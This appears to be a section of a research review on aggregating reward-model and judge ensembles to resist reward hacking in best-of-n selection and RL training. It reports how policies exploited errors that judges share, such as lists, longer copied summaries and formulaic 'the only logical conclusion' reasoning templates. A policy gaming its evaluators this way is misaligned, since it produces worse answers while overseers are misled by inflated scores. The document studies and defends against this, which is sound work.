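The August 2026 audit tested selection with light search. Afrin and Shihab used five evaluators to score 32 solutions to each of 320 school mathematics problems. They fitted the rules that needed it on 120 of the problems, estimated error bounds on 80 and ran the test on the remaining 120. An exact check of the final answer determined whether a solution was correct, so the target could not share the evaluators' flaws.

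| Rule | Test problems with a correct solution selected |
|---|---|
| Minimum | 13 |
| Uncertainty-weighted | 13 |
| Covariance-weighted mean | 13 |
| Mean | 12 |
| CARE | 11 |
| Best single evaluator | 9 |

The covariance-weighted mean gives evaluators unequal weights, chosen on the fitting data to make the variance of the combined error small. CARE is a published method that models hidden influences that several evaluators share.

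No rule was reliably better or worse than the mean. For the rules with 13 correct selections, the 95% interval for the difference from the mean runs from two fewer problems correct to five more. The rules could have done much better, because 44 of the 120 problems had at least one correct solution among the 32. But correct solutions were rare, so the test mainly measures how well evaluators recognise one, and it provides little evidence about which rule best resists a policy that produces persuasive wrong solutions.

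The rules did differ in how much they inflated the score of the selected solution. Afrin and Shihab measured inflation after removing each rule's average error on a prompt, which matters for the minimum because its scores are too low nearly everywhere. The best single evaluator inflated the selected score by 0.104 more than the mean did, with a 95% interval of 0.067 to 0.144. Every other rule except covariance weighting also inflated it more than the mean did, including the minimum, even though the minimum selected one more correct solution than the mean. The minimum's guarantee against overstating quality applies only to the absolute score, before the average error is removed.

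Using several evaluators helped more clearly than any choice of rule. Afrin and Shihab tested all 31 possible groups of the five evaluators, which let them compare the full ensemble with the average single evaluator on the same problems. Taking the mean of all five scores selected a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often (interval 0.3 to 5.8) and reduced inflation by 0.107. In their theory, inflation falls because errors cancel in the average.

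### Ensembles as baselines in 2026

The Wasserstein study tested ensembles in policy training, where they did worse than a single reward model. Wang and colleagues trained a policy with 500 million parameters and measured its quality with a separate "gold" reward model that was not used to update the policy. Averaged over five seeds, GRPO with a single reward model improved the gold score by up to 1.27 and PPO by up to 1.20. The uncertainty-weighted ensemble improved it by up to 1.00 and the mean ensemble by up to 0.94. The study's method can also combine scores by taking the minimum, but the published benchmark includes no result for it.

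This comparison shows that combining several reward models can be worse than using one good one, but it is not enough to conclude that ensembles are worse in general. The ensemble combined different small networks, whereas the single reward model had extra training on 20,000 pairs labelled by the gold model. The ensemble's scores were normalized with running z-scores, which can weaken a penalty as the policy changes. The training objective also had no KL penalty, which Coste and colleagues found necessary even with pessimistic rules.

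The measure also doesn't capture whether a rule keeps quality high after the peak, which is much of the purpose of pessimism. Each figure is only the highest gold score reached at any point in training. A developer without a gold model can't stop exactly at the peak, and may prefer a rule with a lower peak and a slower decline.

Wang and colleagues provide some evidence against strong pessimism. They trained one policy to maximise its reward under the worst plausible error in a single reward model, and its gold score peaked at 0.79. Their own method peaked at 1.43. It minimises worst-case regret, which is the gap between the policy's reward and the best reward available under the same plausible error. The advantage depended on the quality of the reward model. The learned model in this benchmark agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of pairs. With a learned model that agreed on 95.2%, all the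 methods finished with similar scores.

Minimising the largest regret can select an exploit when the rule is applied directly to an ensemble. If each member's scores are treated as one plausible reward, the largest regret in the original five-member example is 5.1 for response A, 2.0 for the exploit B and 4.1 for C. The rule selects B because member 3's mistaken score of 6.0 for B gives A and C large regrets. Wang and colleagues limit the total size of the plausible error, but a raw ensemble has no such limit. Discarding outlying scores first would solve the problem in this example. Without B's 6.0, the largest regret is 1.0 for A and 2.3 for C, and the rule selects A.

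Liu and colleagues also tested an ensemble during training. In their language-model experiment, a reward model built on a 70-million-parameter network supplied the training reward, and one built on an 8-billion-parameter network supplied the true reward. They report that the ensemble baseline improved the true reward only slightly over the starting policy. It also did worse than their own method on a worst-case measure, which evaluates a policy using the least favourable reward function that has a given correlation with the training reward. The small gain in true reward is the more informative finding, because their method optimises the worst-case measure directly and the ensemble does not. The experiment includes only one ensemble, so it provides no evidence about which aggregation rule to use.

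### The comparisons still missing

None of the five studies reports both a policy trained on the median and one trained on the minimum of the same ensemble members' scores. None tests a trimmed mean, which discards some scores and averages the rest, in selection or training, and none removes scores by their distance from the median. RoPoLL tested medians by injecting errors into judges' scores and trained no policy. Only Eisenstein and colleagues report training results for the median, using clean human labels and ensemble members of at most 3 billion parameters. No study tests the median in selection with more than 64 candidates.

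Comparisons under light search are unlikely to show which rule is better. Suppose the median and the minimum lead to different verdicts on 10% of prompts and their true win rates differ by 0.6 points, as in two rows of the selection table. An experiment would need about 22,000 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, and a difference that small hardly matters to a developer. Heavy search and long training are better conditions to test, because Coste and colleagues found differences between the rules there.

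The best-of-n experiment with noisy labels would be a good starting point for testing the median, because the mean failed there and the minimum didn't. The median's result would depend on how many of the five members overrate the responses that the mean selects at n = 12,500. If one or two usually do, the median should prevent the failure as well as the minimum does, while discarding less information about good responses, but if three or four usually do, it will fail along with the mean. The rise in variance during PPO is compatible with either case, but counting the members that overrate each selected response would show which is true without further training.

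## Errors that all members share

When all five members overrate a response, the mean, the median and the minimum all overrate it too. Ensembles raised average quality in most of the experiments described so far, but some of the responses from policies trained against them exploited errors that every member shared.

### Exploits that survived the ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against ensembles that averaged the scores of 770-million-parameter reward models with different pretraining seeds. They compared the policies' outputs with the preference data and found five large shifts. About 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists, among preferred and rejected responses alike, but lists made up roughly half of the dialogue policy's outputs after training. The summarisation policy doubled both the length of its summaries and the amount of text it copied from the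 original post. Training for factual accuracy made news summaries shorter and less specific, with fewer numbers, which left little in them that could be false.

When policies were trained against single members, lists rose to about half of outputs with three of the five, so the other two may reward lists less. If so, taking the minimum might have limited this exploit, but taking the median would not have. The changes in the summaries appeared with every member.

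Eisenstein and colleagues argue that ensemble members share errors because they disagree usefully only near their training data. Preferred summaries in that data were slightly longer than rejected ones, so every member could learn that longer summaries are better. Few were as long as the summaries the policy later produced, so the members couldn't learn when extra length stops helping. A policy can therefore produce long summaries for which all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction and give similar scores. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that other ways of estimating uncertainty, such as randomly switching off parts of one network to get several scores, have the same weakness.

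Evaluators from different developers can also share an exploit. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, a policy trained against one language model learned to write formulaic reasoning with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Training against the average of four evaluators from different model families led to similar templates. According to the paper, most of the evaluators endorsed these templates, though it gives no counts.

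### How many members an ensemble is worth

Afrin and Shihab split each score into three parts:

score of member j = quality of the response + member j's offset for the prompt + member j's error on the response.

The offset cancels between mean scores, but a shared preference for lists doesn't. It belongs in the third part, because it raises some responses above others. Suppose each of k members has errors with variance s², and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ. The sum of the errors then contains k variances of s² and k(k − 1) covariances of ρs². Dividing by k² gives

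variance of the mean error = s² × [1/k + (k − 1)ρ/k].

The second term approaches ρs² as members are added, so averaging never removes it. Dividing s² by this variance gives the effective number of members, which is the number of independent members whose mean would be equally noisy:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Five members whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.7, independent members. This effective number stays below 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, no matter how many members a developer adds.

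| Correlation of errors | 3 members | 5 members | 10 members | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Afrin and Shihab estimated an effective number of about 1.5 for four real reward models, two built on DeBERTa and one each on Gemma and Mistral. The true figure may be higher. They had no direct measure of quality for this test, so they measured errors against a fifth reward model, built on Llama. Any mistake by that model enters all four measured errors equally and looks like an error the four share. If all five models made independent errors with variance 1, the measured correlation between the four members' errors would be 0.5, and their effective number would appear to be 1.6 instead of 4.

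Using two outside measures with unrelated errors would remove this distortion. A developer would measure the members' errors against each outside measure separately, then take the covariance between the two sets of results, in which the outside measures' own errors cancel. This worked in a simulation, but good outside measures are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab found that two held-out reward models' rankings of responses had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

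Comparing models with human labels gives a firmer estimate of how much their errors overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people on each of 1,000 items. The average error correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. On pairs of chatbot responses, a task closer to reward modelling, they were equivalent to 2.0. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or estimating each judge's pattern of errors, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

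### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

Suppose all five members score a long summary at 2.0 and a short one at 1.0. The long summary may be 1 point better, or the two may be equally good and every member overrates the long one by 1 point. The scores are identical in both cases.

Afrin and Shihab prove this. Their proof uses any quantity h that varies between responses and averages zero over the candidates for a prompt. If h is added to the true quality of each response and subtracted from every member's error, every score stays the same and the average error stays zero, but the true ranking of the responses can be completely different. The two cases therefore can't be distinguished from the scores alone. Afrin and Shihab state the result for judges' scores and the disagreement between them, but because the proof leaves every score unchanged, it also covers the median, the minimum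 and any form of depth.

An error that all members share also carries over in full to the combined reward. Adding c to all five scores raises the mean, the median, a trimmed mean and the minimum by c. The uncertainty-weighted and entropic rewards also rise by c, because the differences between members stay the same.

Low disagreement among members is poor evidence that a reward is accurate. If each member's error is a shared part plus an independent part, the variance across k members is on average (k − 1)/k times the variance of the independent part, and the shared part does not affect it. For example, suppose that in one ensemble of five, the shared part has variance 1 and the independent part has variance 0.25, while a second ensemble of five has no shared part and an independent part with variance 2. The first ensemble's variance across members is an eighth as large (0.2 against 1.6),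 but the variance of its mean error is more than twice as large (1.05 against 0.4). A penalty on disagreement would therefore fall mainly on the second ensemble, although its mean is more reliable.

Getting past this limit requires either an outside measure of quality or an assumption about how the errors arise. CARE, one of the six rules in the mathematics test, makes such assumptions and did no better there than the mean. A little outside information can help a lot. The meta-evaluation study repeated its training against a single evaluator but included the correct answer in some of the evaluator's prompts. With answers in 10% of the prompts, accuracy stayed stable, and with answers in 1% it fell slightly instead of collapsing. Those were school mathematics problems with known answers, and a developer training a general assistant mostly lacks such answers.

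### A limit on what search can exploit

A developer who can't detect a shared error can still bound the damage from best-of-n sampling. Let v be the variance of the mean score's error, and assume that this error has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with the same variance. For any positive λ, the exponential of λ times the largest error among n candidates is at most the sum of the exponentials for all n, and each of those averages at most exp(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ shows that the expected largest error is at most

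(log n)/λ + λv/2.

This is smallest at λ = √(2 log n / v), which gives the bound that Afrin and Shihab prove:

expected overstatement of the selected response ≤ √(2v log n),

apart from the prompt offset. The expected loss of quality compared with the best of the n candidates is at most twice this. The selected response had the highest mean score, so its quality can fall short of the best candidate's only by as much as its error exceeds that candidate's.

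With five members, s² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, v is 0.6. The bound on overstatement is then 2.35 for 100 candidates and 3.32 for 10,000. If the errors were independent, the bounds would be 1.36 and 1.92. With ρ still 0.5, adding members without limit would lower the bound for 100 candidates only to 2.15. Reducing the correlation therefore lowers the bound much more than adding members does.

The bound was loose in a test with two reward models and 32 candidates, where the largest error averaged 1.02 and the formula gave 2.20. Afrin and Shihab also compared one reward model with the ensemble of four. With the ensemble, the overstatement of the selected response's score fell by 33% for one policy and 46% for another, but the loss of quality fell by only 10% and 16%. These comparisons used single panels and had no paired intervals, but they suggest that an ensemble can reduce overstatement much more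 than it improves the selection.

The effective number and this bound apply to the mean and to any other average with fixed weights. The median and the minimum can take their values from different members for different responses, so v can't be calculated from the correlations in the same way. If the members' errors are jointly normal, a standard inequality gives both rules a bound of the same form, measured from the rule's own average error. This bound uses the variance of the noisiest member in place of v, so it is no better than the bound for using that member alone.

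Afrin and Shihab prove one search guarantee for any rule fixed in advance, including the median and the minimum. It requires scores on a bounded scale and two outside measures of quality whose errors are unrelated to each other and to the rule's error. A developer estimates the variance of the rule's error from pairs of responses to the same prompts, adds a margin for sampling error, and uses the total in a bound like the one above. On mathematics problems with 80 such pairs, the typical variance estimate was 0.017, but the margin was 0.61, so every resulting limit was as wide as the scale. A useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

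### When most members share the error

The choice of rule matters when most of the members, but not all, share an error. Suppose some of five members overrate a response by 1 point and the rest score it correctly. The table shows how much of the error ends up in the reward.

| Members that overrate it | Mean | Mean of the middle three | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
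| 2 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When three or four members are wrong, the accurate members are the outliers, so the median and trimming by distance from the median both discard their scores. Trimming is then worse than taking the plain mean, which gives the accurate members some weight. Taking the minimum blocks the exploit completely, but only if at least one member is accurate.

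Among language-model judges, the majority often outvotes a correct minority. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* identified a group of judges, within a panel of ten, whose errors were correlated. Removing that group corrected 104 of the panel's 319 wrong majority votes on RewardBench, a test set of response pairs in which the better response is known. This count does not subtract any correct majority votes that the removal would overturn.

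The average correlation can miss this kind of failure. The same researchers reversed the labels on up to 20% of 2,000 pairs, choosing pairs where judges swayed by the order of the responses already favored the answer that the reversal made wrong. The majority's decisions became less accurate, but the average correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which raised the implied effective number from 3.4 to 6.0 and made the panel look better by that measure.

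In Kohli's data, the label with the most votes was wrong on 280 of the 1,000 items, but all nine judges chose the same wrong label on only 29. Accepting a label only when all nine choose it, which is what the minimum does with yes-or-no verdicts, would therefore cut wrong acceptances by 90%, but it would also cut correct acceptances from 720 to 290. These were ordinary test items, whereas training a policy against the minimum would push it toward more responses like the 29 that all nine judges got wrong.

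### What makes errors differ

Ensemble members vary least when they differ only in their fine-tuning seed. Two of the smallest reward models trained by Eisenstein and colleagues chose the same summary out of 64 as the best 59% of the time if they shared their pretraining and 30% of the time if they didn't. For the largest models, the figures were 43% and 26%. But the exploits described at the start of this section survived even in ensembles with different pretraining seeds, whose members still had the same architecture and were trained on samples of the same text collection.

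Reward models built on different base models differ more systematically. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about freedom and success, and the Gemma-based models to words about love and friendship. The team then trained its own reward models on both bases with the same data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training but remained after 77,000 preference pairs. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to reduce it substantially, and even then reward models built on Qwen, a third family, remained different.

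Switching to another preference dataset made little difference to this gap. Changing the base model therefore looks like a more promising way to get varied members than changing the preference data, and a very large preference dataset may make the members more alike. However, the evidence concerns one-word answers about values, and members that differ on those may still all overrate a long list.

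Preference data can also cause a shared error. If annotators slightly favour longer summaries, training each member on a separate portion of their labels still passes that preference to all of them. Avoiding this would require labels from people without that preference, or labels collected under instructions that don't encourage it.

Studies of model judges suggest that mixing model families reduces shared errors only slightly. Kohli found an average error correlation of 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested the newer models GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on RewardBench. Each was right on 91–93% of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent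 to only 1.4 independent judges. Among smaller open models, changing the prompt style did not affect the correlation. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had a correlation of 0.36–0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

Mixing strong and weak judges produced the most varied errors. The correlation between a leading commercial model's errors and a small open model's was only 0.07, and adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel was not always more accurate, however. Its majority was right on 91.5% of RewardBench pairs, against 93.3% for the three newest models alone, while on a set of safety comparisons it led by 71.3% to 68.0%. The small models were right on only about two thirds of the RewardBench pairs, and a majority vote can tolerate that error rate much better than the minimum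 can.

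## Choosing a rule and checking it during optimisation

No rule suits every ensemble. The choice depends on the mistakes the members make and on how hard the policy will search for them, and a developer can estimate both before training starts. Assuming the scores already share a scale, a workable order is:

1. Find out how the members fail.
2. Measure how far their errors overlap.
3. Estimate how hard the policy will search.
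4. Choose a rule that fits those answers.
5. Test it against the alternatives, on fixed candidates and then in short training runs.
6. Watch for signs of failure during the full run.

### How the members fail

This step needs a few hundred responses with trusted labels, from people or an exact check. Many should be responses that the ensemble scores highly, because an optimiser will select that kind. The developer counts how often each member scores a response far too high or far too low, and reads the raw output for the worst cases.

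| Failure | Repair to try first | Rule it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional wild scores in either direction | Clip scores to a fixed range | Median, or mean of the middle three |
| Unreadable judge output that counts as zero | Rerun the judge, then treat the score as missing | Median, if no repair is possible |
| High scores that the policy finds by search | Add members with different errors | Minimum or second-lowest score |
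| A specialist that catches faults the others miss | Keep its score out of the trimming | The lower of its score and the others' median |
| One poor member | Replace or remove it | Second-lowest score |

Zero is a common default score when a judge's output can't be read. *SLCA-GRPO* (2026), a method for training models to call software tools, gives a summary 0.0 when the parser can't read the judge's rating, so that malformed output never earns reward. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) uses the same default for some of its scoring formats. This is cautious with a single judge, but under the minimum one unreadable rating can pull the whole ensemble's score down to 0. The zero may also have nothing to do with the response. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), failed network requests originally scored 0, and a later recheck changed one stored zero to a 1.

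A judge's failure is harder to notice when the parser replaces its unreadable output with a middling score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that automatically rewrote a judge's instructions and kept the versions that best matched human scores. One rewrite deleted the scoring guide. The judge then produced unreadable text, and the parser filled in a 3 for every score. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the human scores than the original judge's scores were, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system promoted the broken version. Only a human audit caught it. In an ensemble, a member stuck at a middling score would often supply the median.

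Logging failures and leaving them out is safer. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) did this for seven judges, none of which failed on more than 3% of cases. Under the minimum, however, a response can gain slightly by making one judge fail. With independent, normally distributed errors, the lowest of four scores averages 0.13 standard deviations higher than the lowest of five. Developers should therefore check whether failures become more common during training. They should also remove any judge that fails constantly. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), one judge gave readable verdicts on only 54% of a benchmark's items, even with revised instructions, while three others of similar size reached 99–100%.

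### Overlap between members, and the strength of the search

A developer can use the effective number of members to tell whether the choice of rule matters much. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses language models to check product data, ran 21 judge configurations whose errors had an average correlation of 0.36, making them equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a new prompt for a model already on the panel adds little. In Kohli's data, five judges were equivalent to 1.96 independent ones on average, and adding the other four raised this by only 0.22. Spending the money for those four on outside labels would probably do more good.

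The candidate rules should also include using the best single member alone. In Kohli's tests, a majority vote of nine judges roughly matched the best judge on one dataset (72.0% against 71.8%) and scored 6.5 and 2.5 points lower on two others. Those test items were fixed, though, whereas a policy being optimised can exploit one model more easily than several.

For best-of-n, the strength of the search is n. For reinforcement learning, it is the KL divergence that the run will reach, which can be estimated from a pilot run. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, which had no KL penalty, outside quality peaked at between 27 and 45 nats, depending on the method. In terms of the imaginary adversary that Hahami and colleagues use, picking the best of 16 responses corresponds to a weak adversary, for which a rule close to the mean is suitable, while a long training run with no penalty corresponds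 to a strong one, for which a rule close to the minimum is suitable.

### One choice with five members

The following calculation uses invented rates. For each prompt, 10% of the policy's responses are good (quality 1), 1% are exploits (quality −1) and the rest are ordinary (quality 0). Each member independently has a 0.5 chance of scoring an exploit above a good response. Each member also has a 0.1 chance of scoring a good response below an ordinary one. The table gives the average quality of the response that each rule selects from n candidates.

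| Candidates | Median | Second-lowest | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| 16 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 64 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| 256 | −0.45 | 0.24 | 0.85 |

An exploit gets past the median half the time, the second-lowest score 19% of the time and the minimum 3% of the time. The minimum also rejects 41% of the good responses. This is a serious drawback with four candidates, because there may be only one good response among them. With 64 candidates there are about six good responses, so losing some hardly matters, but the chance that at least one exploit gets through grows with the number of candidates.

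Where the rules cross over depends on two assumptions. If members misjudge good responses 2% of the time instead of 10%, the minimum already slightly beats the second-lowest score at 16 candidates (0.77 to 0.76). If a tenth of the exploits fool all five members, the minimum's result at 256 candidates drops from 0.85 to 0.44. It is still the best of the three rules, but searching fewer candidates is a better remedy in that case.

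A developer should put measured rates into the same calculation. The share of exploits is the hardest rate to measure, because exploits are rare until training makes them common.

### Withholding disputed responses

Another option is to leave disputed responses out of training, as Liu and colleagues do in *Judging the Judges* with a method called RaRE (Rubrics as Rewards with Ensembles). Two language models rate each response against a rubric, a list of written criteria. If the ratings differ by more than a set share of the scale, RaRE replaces the response's reward with the average reward of the undisputed responses in its group. Under GRPO, the disputed response therefore contributes nothing to the update.

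The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, and GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family, later regraded some of them.

| Source of the training reward | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite alone | 0.296 | 0.285 |
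| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 | 0.308 |
| Mean of Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.307 | not given |
| The same mean, disputed responses removed | 0.347 | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 | not given |
| The same weighting, disputed responses removed | 0.364 | 0.355 |

Removing about 5% of responses raised the score of the policy trained with the plain mean from 0.307 to 0.347, just above the score with the best single judge. But that policy did worse under the second grader than one trained with DeepSeek alone. Only the version that also gives more weight to the more confident judge came first under both graders. Removal doesn't always help. With whole-number ratings from DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, the policy scored 0.295 even with disputed responses removed, less than with either judge alone.

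Chance may account for part of the gain. On a 1,000-prompt subset, the Gemini and DeepSeek mean scored 0.314 with nothing removed, 0.273 with 2% of responses removed, 0.330 with 5% and 0.251 with 14%. There is no obvious reason why removing 2% would lower the score by four points when removing 5% raises it by nearly two. Scores probably vary by several points between training runs with the same settings, and the published intervals don't include that variation because they come from resampling prompts.

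Liu and colleagues did not test whether a policy can benefit from causing disagreement, but the arithmetic suggests it can, up to a point. Suppose ratings run from 1 to 5, the group's average is 3, and both judges give a bad answer 1. If new wording raises one judge's rating to 5, the answer's plain mean rises to 3. Removal also gives it 3, the group's average, while the minimum stays at 1. Under removal, a dispute therefore spares a bad answer its penalty and takes away a good answer's advantage, but it can't lift either above average.

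This protection persists as the policy improves, because a disputed answer always receives exactly the current average. If each update changed a response's log-probability in proportion to its reward minus the average, a type of answer that always caused disputes would keep its share of the output indefinitely. The rule also misses smaller exploits. With a threshold of 1.2 points, raising one judge's rating from 3 to 4.2 causes no dispute and adds 0.6 to the mean. The published runs lasted only 100 steps, so these problems had little time to develop.

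Removal can also discard correct low ratings. In additional runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, RaRE removed a quarter of 25,600 responses, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.6% of those. One response argued for overriding a child's refusal to donate bone marrow, although the rubric required it to state that the refusal should stand. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 and DeepSeek rated it 1.96. Taking the minimum would have penalised that response. When one judge gives the higher rating this consistently, correcting that judge or taking the lower score looks better than removal.

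A larger ensemble needs a higher threshold. If the models' errors are independent and normal, the gap between the highest and lowest error averages 2.3 standard deviations for five models, compared with 1.1 for two.

### Testing the rules on the same candidates

The test that takes the least compute needs no training. The developer samples a large set of responses to each of a few hundred prompts, scores each response once with every ensemble member, and applies each rule to the first 4 responses, the first 16, the first 64 and so on. Afrin and Shihab nested their candidate sets in this way, with sizes from 2 to 32, so every comparison between rules used the same prompts and responses. The developer then uses an outside measure to grade only the responses that the rules select. If the quality of a rule's selections on that measure starts to fall as the number of candidates grows, the search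 has begun to exploit the rule.

The test needs to measure choices among responses to the same prompt. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones, so a judge can correlate well with the reference labels overall just by giving higher scores to responses on the first kind of prompt. Landesberg's main judge had a correlation of 0.47 over all responses, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. The published variance shares imply that agreement within prompts accounts for only about 0.06 of the 0.47. The judge picked the best of four responses 31.6% of the time and achieved 21% of the possible gain over a random pick.

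Easy comparisons also make a judge look more accurate than it is. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful responses, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and the captured gain to 67%, although the judge was no better at telling similar responses apart. The test candidates should therefore come from the policy that the developer intends to optimise.

The outside measure should also not depend on the instructions given to the ensemble members. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a policy on medical questions using a strong judge and a rubric (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Three leading models then compared the trained policy with the original. They chose the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the original on 78.4% when they didn't. This was because the trained policy's answers were more complete but less correct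 and much less concise.

Rules that pass this test go on to short training runs, which the developer should compare at equal KL instead of equal numbers of steps. A rule that flattens the scores slows training, as *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes, and can look safe only because the policy has hardly moved. The developer should compare whole curves of quality against KL instead of single points, because quality can peak at a different KL under each rule. Wang and colleagues found that quality on an outside measure peaked at 27 nats for plain PPO, 33 for the mean of an ensemble and 36 for the uncertainty-weighted rule.

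Each rule should be run with several seeds and judged by its worst run as well as its average. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* simulated a choice among three responses with noisy scores. A policy that ignored the uncertainty ended up worse than its starting point 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for one that moved less towards responses with uncertain scores. A developer who can do only one full run may reasonably accept a lower average in exchange for a smaller chance of ending up worse than the starting point.

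### Warning signs during training

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a practical schedule in which the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both grade the policy's answers to unfamiliar prompts every 20 steps. A fixed bias in either judge only shifts its curve up or down, so the warning sign is a widening gap between the two curves. With an ensemble, the developer can also log at each check which members' scores the combining rule uses and which it discards.

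| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The combined score rises while outside quality falls | The policy is exploiting the ensemble | Stop, go back to the best checkpoint, and continue only with a stronger KL penalty |
| The rule trims one member ever more often | That member fails on the new responses, or the others share an error | Label a sample of those responses and retrain whichever members are wrong |
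| One member supplies most of the minima | The reward has become that member's score | Label a sample; if the member is wrong, use the second-lowest score while retraining it |
| Disagreement shrinks while length or format shifts | The members share an error | Stop, and retrain the members on labelled new responses |

The combined score does not show when to stop training. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy on medical questions against a weak judge, the policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, but the training judge's score was still at or near its highest at the end. Among the rubric criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit, the share that all three outside judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%.

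A cheaper check proposed for rubric-based training needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer measures how much less probable those answers are under the policy when the rubric is removed. This gap narrows while the policy is learning what the rubric asks for. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in quality as scored by an outside judge. The check can't be used with reward models that have no written criteria.

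A change in how often each member gives the lowest score is easy to detect. If the developer checks the top response to each of 300 prompts, each member's expected share of 20% has a standard error of 2.3 points, so a rise to 30% is very unlikely to be chance. The count doesn't show whether that member's low scores are correct, so the developer needs to check them against labels before changing the rule.

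Shrinking disagreement among the reward models is the sign most easily mistaken for success. If answers are also getting longer, a length penalty is a quick remedy to try. When Liu and colleagues used one with GPT-4o-mini as the only judge, the average answer fell from 3,869 characters to 1,815 and the HealthBench score rose from 0.296 to 0.314, though that test cut off long answers, which favours short ones.

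A stronger KL penalty mostly delays the exploit. Retraining the ensemble members corrects their scores, provided that the new labels don't repeat the old mistake. The developer labels responses from the current policy, adds them to the original preference data, retrains the members and puts their scores back on a common scale. Policy training should then restart from a checkpoint that predates the exploit, because a policy that already uses it in nearly every answer produces few alternatives for the new reward to reinforce.
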